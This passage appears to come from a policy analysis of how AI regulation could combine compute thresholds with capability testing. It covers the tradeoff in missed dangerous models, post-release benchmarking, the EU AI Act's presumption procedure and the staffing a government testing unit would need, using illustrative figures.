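The combined design places far fewer harmless models under full duties, but it also misses the largest number of dangerous ones. A dangerous model can escape these duties either because its training compute is below the threshold or because testers fail to find its dangerous ability. The numbers are invented, but any design that imposes full duties only on models that pass the threshold and are not cleared by tests has this drawback.

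The regulator can reduce both kinds of miss. To catch models like the three that the tests wrongly cleared, it could reverse the burden of proof and drop duties only when a model clearly falls short. OpenAI applied a similar principle when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical level. If this rule caught two of the three but kept 12 harmless models under full duties instead of 4, the regulator might well accept that.

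The five dangerous models below the threshold need another route to full testing. Once a model is on sale, officials can run a cheap set of benchmarks on it as ordinary customers and require full testing if it scores surprisingly well. If four of the five were fully tested this way, and testing again identified four in five dangerous models, the regulator would catch about three more. But it would catch them only after release, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

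The AI Act comes close to this design. Its presumption is the first stage, and the provider's right to contest it could serve as the second, but the Commission has no deadline to respond. A standard set of tests and a fixed time to decide, such as 90 days, would make the second stage work for ordinary cases. The US state laws have no second stage.

Staffing limits how many models a government can test. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 17 above 10^26. If each model needed four testers for six weeks, and a tester worked 46 weeks a year, testing every new model above the lower threshold would take about 17 people, and testing those above the higher one would take about 9. Seventeen is nearly half of the 36-person unit that enforces the EU's rules, and few of its staff are likely to be specialists in hacking or virology.
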